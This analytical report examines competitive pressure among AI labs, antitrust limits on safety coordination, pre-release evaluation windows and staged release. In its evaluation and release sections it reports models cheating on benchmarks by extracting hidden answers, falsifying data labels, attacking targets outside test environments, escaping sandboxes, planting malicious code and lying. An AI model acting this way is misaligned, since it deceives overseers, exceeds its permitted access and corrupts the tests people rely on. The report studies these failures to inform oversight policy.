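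The 91% figure needs considerable caution because it depends on Gan removing the contest first. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research and then removes the contest, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if removed first, 20% if removed second, and 44% on average. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, much as in the two-company example, where removing either one is enough to stop the companies from cutting review time.

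More importantly, the speed of the race is an assumption of the model. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then set the contest's strength high enough to explain that choice. No strength can explain it if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed probability is below about 12%. The labs also choose one research share at the start and never react to events, and the common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The model is therefore more useful for showing how the forces interact than for measuring them.

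Gan also predicts that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which asks companies for safety controls and audits, will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs take more care. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would respond by racing harder. The prediction that the race will not slow follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord, because the model leaves out any effect of audits on what a company gains from speed. An audit could have such an effect if it delayed a release or embarrassed the company in front of its customers.

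If one of the three labs voluntarily slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. If instead every lab published all its capability research immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger, but in their model a team learns how strong its rivals are without becoming stronger itself, whereas in Gan's it receives everything they have discovered.

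### What people do in a race

People may behave differently from the calculating companies in mathematical models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2.

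A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

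Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, people chose it 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference (about a third of a standard deviation) that only just reached statistical significance.

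The findings behind the paper's title are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. The clearest is that players appeared to imitate their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model, if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

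The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. Each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but only when both players had just chosen Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.11). When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with a larger lead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. The data are therefore too weak to support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

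No group played without a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The harm also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in the models of AI races it falls on everyone. Still, people took a gamble that was terrible for them about as often as one that was only bad, so a company's fear of its own losses may not be enough to keep its reviews long. If people do copy their rivals, companies might copy a competitor's visible caution as well as its haste.

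### The case for a race to the top

Dario Amodei has argued for years that competition can spread responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market forces push others to adopt it. The main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and adds that competitors can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them.

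Even a company with little goodwill could have reason to keep a long review. In the two-company example, cutting a review gains a company only $10 million. If a short review cost it more than that in lost customers, failed hires or expected damages in court, it would keep the long review even if its rival did not. Liability is an especially direct incentive because it makes the company pay for some of the harm that would otherwise fall on others.

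But if the contract were worth $1 billion and everything else stayed the same, cutting review time would gain a company $280 million, and a $10 million penalty would not deter it. Reputation may therefore protect long reviews in an ordinary market but fail to do so when companies believe the winner will dominate the industry.

Companies' actions give the argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, partly to show that competitors could work together on safety. In 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. Anthropic also gave up sales when it limited Mythos Preview to a few partners, and OpenAI paused frontier training in August after a model escaped its sandbox.

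None of these cases shows clearly that the market rewarded caution. Embedded evaluators spread partly because of a government, not just competition, and OpenAI stopped training after a failure that would have been hard to ignore. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, but this is a chief executive's account of his own company. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says, by contrast, that major developers have already proven that their incentives do not lead them to protect the public.

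The record on review time is less encouraging. Anthropic, the company most closely associated with the race to the top, gave itself 24 hours to assess Mythos Preview before internal use, and press reports describe other developers cutting the time for testing before release. One likely reason is that a company can improve its reputation only through what people can see. A job candidate can easily learn whether a company admits outside evaluators, but not how many days it spent testing a model before its own engineers started using it. Concern for reputation therefore probably does more to encourage public commitments than longer internal reviews.

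Amodei accepts that the race to the bottom is real and that his strategy contains a tension, because a company that leads has more influence on others but also speeds up the field. The same difficulty appears in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Amodei now wants legislation to set the pace, but he rejects stopping development entirely, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

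### Why companies can't simply agree

The two companies in the example would both sign a contract to keep four-week reviews, but that contract might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four ways of pausing development when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

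| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, though objective tests might persuade a court to use the rule of reason |
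| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells companies to pause | None |

A promise to review every model for at least four weeks would delay products, so it most resembles the pausing agreement. Pauses that a company makes alone carry the least legal risk, but in Gan's model they achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would.

Joint safety research carries less antitrust risk than an agreement to pause. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Ventures that notify the government are also liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover companies that design tests together or compare measures of robustness. But it excludes agreements that restrict the distribution of products, so it probably excludes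 pauses. The federal antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) nevertheless argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the recent debate suggests.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The next day, its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and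 Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that their decision to go ahead shows intent.

These are allegations, and companies can talk about safety without agreeing to slow down. Stan notes that the complaint does not call the safety concerns fake. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This fits Felstead's analysis that companies can obey a common rule but may not be free to write one themselves.

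An exemption from Congress would remove the problem, but it has few supporters outside the industry. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable because an agreement that gives everyone more time for review also protects the leaders from competition. One expert on the Chamber of Commerce's panel recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition.

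Most of the panel opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter. In these letters, the Department of Justice tells a company how it would respond to a proposed arrangement. One panelist doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against competition at all, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers avoid price competition on grounds of public safety. Guidance also would not prevent private lawsuits like the one filed in September.

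## How long outside evaluators get before a release

A developer may let outside evaluators test a new model during part of the review window. METR has done this for many models. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio for abilities that could help someone misuse biology. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do similar work. The developer decides who gets access and for how long, so a developer in a hurry can shorten the evaluators' testing time as well as its own.

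### The steps of an evaluation

Before an evaluation begins, the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement and the developer provides access to the right versions of the model. The evaluator needs a version without safeguards to test for dangerous abilities, because a refusal doesn't show what the model could have done. To test the safeguards, it needs the version that customers will use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026, METR received the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the notes a model writes while working out an answer (METR, 2026).

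The evaluator can then reuse old tests quickly, but needs new ones for new behavior. After several cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects, AISI built a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This small change in the instructions reduced the rate about thirtyfold, and an evaluator can discover such an effect only by rewriting the test and running it again. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card on release day.

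Evaluators try different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning to draw out a model's full ability, a process they call elicitation. An evaluator who stops too early may mistake a poor set-up for a weak model. The Frontier Model Forum includes repeated rounds of elicitation in its phases of expert testing. It says this testing usually takes a couple of weeks, but worrying early findings or wider consultation can extend it.

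Rare behavior takes many runs to find. In one of Apollo's tests, also described in the Astra system card, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, an evaluator who could do only 100 runs would have an 84% chance of missing the behavior (0.9983¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.84). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 1,760 runs. If the developer's connection allowed ten runs an hour, the test would take more than a week.

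Experts also attack the safeguards by hand. CAISI had a week with Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it on this work, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published testing periods. The slowest tests simulate a large part of an attack, for instance by giving novices a series of laboratory tasks and comparing those who have the model with those who don't. The Frontier Model Forum says such studies may not be feasible for every model and suggests running them periodically instead of before each release.

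Analysis can take longer than the tests themselves. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in these tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depends on how it scores the cheating:

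| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. With more days of access, it would have done more runs, but it would still have had to decide how to treat the cheating, and its tests would still have had too few hard tasks.

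Finally, the developer needs time to act on the result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an unusually complete timeline. SecureBio received access on Monday 26 October and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. It had tested whether the model would help someone get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the model now refused every request even without the filters. (With the filters on, it had refused throughout, but SecureBio points out that users can sometimes get around filters.)

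SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. OpenAI could fix the weakness because SecureBio found it in the first week. If the finding had first appeared in the final report, OpenAI would have had one full working day to deal with it, unless it postponed the release.

### Documented access periods

| Model and date | Evaluator | Access or testing time before release |
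|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside experts | Recruitment began about seven months before release; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (February 2024) | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Outside red teamers | About ten weeks, with changing versions |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week for most of the work |
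| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of testing; first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
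| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | AISI | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | Nearly three weeks from first access to final report |

The rows up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Its compiler produced it with an AI model and checked only some entries, but the document quotes a system card or an evaluator's report for almost every figure. The later rows come from what the developers and evaluators published, except the Mythos 5.1 row, which comes from press reports. SecureBio confirms the dates for GPT-5.5 in its own report.

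Disclosure is selective, and for many models nobody has published how long outside testing lasted. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol lists the kinds of access METR had but not for how long. Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts, which require evaluators to submit their publications for written approval. OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR did not change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol after this review, but it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information.

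Evaluators may also have less working time than their days of access suggest. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, included the Easter weekend, leaving at most six weekdays. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, but its connection was fast enough for large numbers of runs on only two of them. Some figures in the table count the days an evaluator had access and others count the days it spent testing, which is probably why OpenAI and METR give different lengths for o3.

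The tested version may also differ from the released one. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for a checkpoint that SecureBio had been told was representative of the launch version. Outside evaluators usually have to take the developer's word that a checkpoint is representative.

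### Whether the periods are getting shorter

The best way to look for a trend is to follow one evaluator and one developer over time. The time METR got with OpenAI models rose from six days in 2024 to about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio's time more than doubled between April and November 2026. AISI's time with Anthropic models fell overall, from about a week for Sonnet 4.5 and eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 and none for Mythos 5.1. But this series leaves out Mythos 5, which AISI also tested.

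Evaluation periods therefore show no clear trend across the industry since late 2024. Most documented periods last between three days and three weeks. The large drop came earlier, from the months that OpenAI spent on GPT-4 to the days or weeks that became usual afterwards. This comparison is rough, because the GPT-4 figure covers a long program with many experts, while most of the later ones cover a single organization's tests. Evaluators can also become shorter of time even when the periods stay the same length, if each test has to cover more new ability than the last.

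The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers of o3 only days, according to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automated tests.

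METR had at least 15 days with o3, so not every tester had only a few days. The Financial Times's point about depth is harder to answer. OpenAI had promised misuse tests in which testers train a model further on dangerous material to see what a determined user could get out of it. These tests need custom data and outside experts, and the newspaper reported that OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. When a schedule tightens, slow tests like these are the most likely to be dropped, and a table of access periods would not show that they were missing.

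### What testers say about short access

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers again said they were getting days instead of weeks. They also described sharing one connection to a model with other testers. The developer caps how fast they can use the connection, so they cannot finish large tests before the release. The arithmetic on rare behavior suggests that a week of such access may contain less testing than two days of fast access.

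Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short periods, limited connections and expensive tests all result from companies granting access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said. An evaluator who demands more time may lose access to the next model, and so has a reason to accept a period it considers too short and to be careful about complaining in public. The published record may therefore understate the problem.

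Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that the decision caused concern inside the British government. AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though both models were available only to selected US organizations, so limited availability alone may not explain the refusal. Security is another possible reason. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorized actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real project, and Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations.

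Mythos 5.1 did get some outside testing. Anthropic reported that a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Ticong notes, however, that losing access before release matters even if AISI can test the model later, because its findings would come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. AISI's findings had led to such changes in earlier work with Anthropic.

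Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than these dates imply. It decided not to give any formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

Apollo published test results for GPT-6 Astra showing that the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo believed that low rates of misbehavior did not provide substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it reliably does what its developers intend), because the testing period was short and the model frequently remarked that someone might be testing it.

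The second approach gives the public more information. Other researchers can compare the numbers with those of later models, and the system card prints the warning next to them. The risk for the evaluator is that a reader who skips the warning will remember a very low rate of misbehavior with Apollo's name beside it. Declining to give an assessment avoids that risk but gives the public almost no information. In neither case did the developer postpone the release until Apollo could reach a firm conclusion.

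### The standard of 20 business days

The EU Code of Practice contains the nearest thing to an official minimum. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Code's guidance that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. (Systemic risks are dangers on the scale of a whole society, such as help with biological weapons.) AEF-1, a standard for outside assessments that SecureBio tries to follow, gives the same figure for the time evaluators often need to complete all the stages of an evaluation when a system is substantially new.

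Few of the documented periods meet the standard of 20 working days. GPT-5 comes closest among recent models. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before release, but it is unclear whether its access lasted that long, and it had shared preliminary results by 17 July. SecureBio took 15 weekdays for its full assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, each 15% of the standard.

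These comparisons don't prove that anyone broke the Code, which is voluntary. The passage describes how long an evaluation should take but not who should do it, so a company could give its own staff 20 days and outsiders three. OpenAI's own work on GPT-6 Astra clearly lasted longer than Apollo's. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before release, describes further evidence and evaluations since an earlier assessment that the model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Because the passage says "most", a company could also argue that a particular risk or method needs less time.

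The figure looks reasonable. SecureBio's 15 weekdays consisted of five to reach preliminary findings, five until the updated versions arrived and five to finish. SecureBio already had its main tests when it started, and if it had needed another week to build a new one, the total would have been 20. Large studies with human participants would take even longer. A fixed minimum would also help evaluators who are afraid to ask for more time, because they could point to the standard instead of negotiating for each model.

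### Whether short tests can be enough

Developers can defend short evaluation periods by arguing that automated tests are fast, that evaluators can start on earlier checkpoints, and that many new models differ little from the last one. Each argument has some merit.

Automated tests give useful results quickly. SecureBio needed less than a week to find that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal rate for a dangerous kind of request had fallen from 100% to 2.1%. It had a test ready and results from earlier models for comparison, so the change was clear.

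But automation mainly reduces the time needed to run tests, and people still have to build them. Building them is getting harder as models become too capable for the existing tests. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest test of this kind, without deliberately planting any way in. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that both models broke in with their cybersecurity safeguards turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours, according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

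Once a model passes the hardest test available, evaluators can't tell how much more it can do. They then need a harder test, which can be expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, based on serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten could cost up to $1 million, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. An evaluator can't buy and prepare such material in the week before a release. It would have to start months earlier, without knowing which abilities the next model will have.

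Giving evaluators earlier checkpoints solves part of this problem because they can prepare their tests while the developer is still training the model. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, also wants outside testing during training because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI gave outside testers versions of GPT-4o about ten weeks before launch.

A model tested early may change before release. A former OpenAI employee quoted by the Financial Times called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the final model, while OpenAI replied that the two were nearly identical. After an update in the second week, GPT-6.2 Astra went from almost no refusals on one test to refusing every time. That change was an improvement, but a late change could also weaken a safeguard that evaluators had already approved. Early access can therefore replace a long period at the end only if evaluators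 also get the final version for long enough to repeat their most important tests. If a full set of automated tests takes two days, for example, an evaluator with months of earlier access might need only a week with the final version.

The Frontier Model Forum supports the third defense. In its view, automated comparisons with older models are often enough when early indicators suggest a small improvement. This is sensible, because full expert testing of every minor update would use up time that evaluators need for larger advances.

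A new model can be similar to its predecessor in ability but have weaker safeguards, so similar ability scores don't justify skipping safeguard tests. SecureBio found no distinct step up in biological ability between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model scored about three percentage points higher on a virology test and lower on some other tests. A developer looking only at those scores could have justified a light assessment, which might have missed the loss of refusals. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI also found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and it adjusted what they refuse.

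A model's similarity to others is also weaker evidence when it is close to a threshold. METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, so it used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond others and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That inference was reasonable for a model well short of the threshold. Less than five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement, one level below Critical. With less distance left to Critical, an unexpectedly large improvement could take a model past it, and evaluators would need a direct measurement to find out.

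## Staged release and use inside the company

If doubts about a model remain when testing ends, its developer can use a staged release, giving access to a few users at first and to more later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers can use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. No standard sets how long a stage should last, but substantial research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

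Staged release is different from delay, withdrawal and withholding:

- Delay keeps a model from everyone outside the company until later. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
- Withdrawal ends access that people already have. One example is the US directive of June 2026 that ended access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Olang' (2026), in *A Eulogy for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a satirical obituary for the two models, writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.
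- Withholding means not releasing a model at all, although the company's own staff may go on using it.

Delaying a release gives reviewers more time but no evidence from real use. A staged release provides that evidence, but it exposes some people to the model before reviewers know how it behaves in practice.

After the delay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in steps only days apart. Selected organizations got access first, on 3 September, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days may be enough to find an obvious flaw but leave little time to fix it and test the fix. OpenAI planned a slower schedule for the most dangerous ability, advanced cybersecurity work. Only a small group of testers could use the model for this at first, and OpenAI said it would extend access to more defenders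 later.

### How smaller steps buy time

Suppose that each week one user in 10,000 tries to do serious harm with a model (an invented figure). Ten million users would make about 1,000 attempts a week, but 1,000 users would make only one every ten weeks. A gap in the safeguards therefore does much less damage if the first release is small. The developer can check its logs for signs of a gap and fix it before giving the next group access. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, a single fix applies to all users.

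But a small group also produces little evidence. In a four-week trial with those 1,000 users, there is a 67% chance that nobody attempts anything harmful, so the developer could learn almost nothing from a clean record about misuse among ten million users. If the developer has picked trustworthy partners, misuse is rarer still. A small first step is better for finding accidents and misbehavior by the model itself, which can happen to honest users too. To learn about misuse, the developer needs a middle step of, for example, 100,000 users. That group would produce about ten attempts a week, enough to find weak safeguards at a hundredth of the full exposure.

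Staging can also help people who never use the model. If the model can find security flaws in software, its developer can give the companies that maintain the software access first, so that they can find and repair the flaws before attackers have anything similar. This helps only if they can make the repairs in time.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, so at first it released only the smallest of the model's four versions.

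| Release | Parameters | Size compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.9 times |

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI hoped to use the nine months to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to large language models. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), reported minimal evidence of misuse. This finding, the beneficial uses OpenAI had seen and its work with outside partners made the company more confident about releasing the larger versions.

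The lesson from OpenAI's staged release is limited, because little misuse of a small model may mean that the large one is safe too, or only that the small one was not worth misusing. Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the largest version in February. OpenAI also published the weights at each step, so it could learn from one version before releasing the next but could not take any version back.

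A nine-month staged release like GPT-2's would also be very long now. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index, put the index's recent growth at 28.8 points a year. At that rate, the index would rise almost 22 points in nine months, nearly three times the roughly 8-point jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The final version of a model released on that schedule would be far behind the frontier when it came out.

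### The Mythos models and the head start for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview by user instead of by model size. The model was good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that Anthropic expected attacks to become more frequent and destructive if such abilities spread without safeguards. Because the same skill helps people find flaws and fix them, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* offered the model to organizations responsible for widely used software and infrastructure, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

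About 150 organizations received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept its more dangerous counterpart, Mythos 5, restricted. On 21 August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available inside its security product, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which often has few paid maintainers.

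Anthropic chose who got early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make such choices. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after publishing unflattering results, a fear Lawrence Chan described among outside evaluators. A board might also give early access to organizations that a company has no commercial reason to favor.

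Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. Researchers using Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to an article by the digital agency Mostly Serious. When Anthropic first published these results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, though that figure covers only the first weeks and not later fixes. But Anthropic later wrote that the bottleneck in cybersecurity was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. Many partners were using the model to write patches and to check new software before releasing it.

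Finding flaws faster does not help much unless repairs also speed up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that defenders find 3,000 flaws at once and can repair 250 a month. If attackers get a comparable model after six months, half the flaws are still open. If defenders had found 6,000 flaws instead, 4,500 would still be open, but if they had repaired 500 a month, none of the original 3,000 would be. The money for open-source maintainers may therefore do more for security than giving another large company access. Even a finished patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

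Hurried patching can also cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence blamed this kind of patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. Several other large outages happened in the same week, but only the NSA's was clearly tied to hurried patching. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own.

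### A release stopped by tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

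Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. The company had built a test in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. But AISI saw GPT-6 Astra attack targets outside its simulated exercise, so the perfect score depended on the test used. The failure of GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that good results for one version may not hold for the next, even within the same family.

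OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as a replacement on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Before the launch, SecureBio found missing refusals in the replacement, a new weakness that OpenAI then fixed. A company that replaces a rejected model therefore has to test for new faults as well as the old ones.

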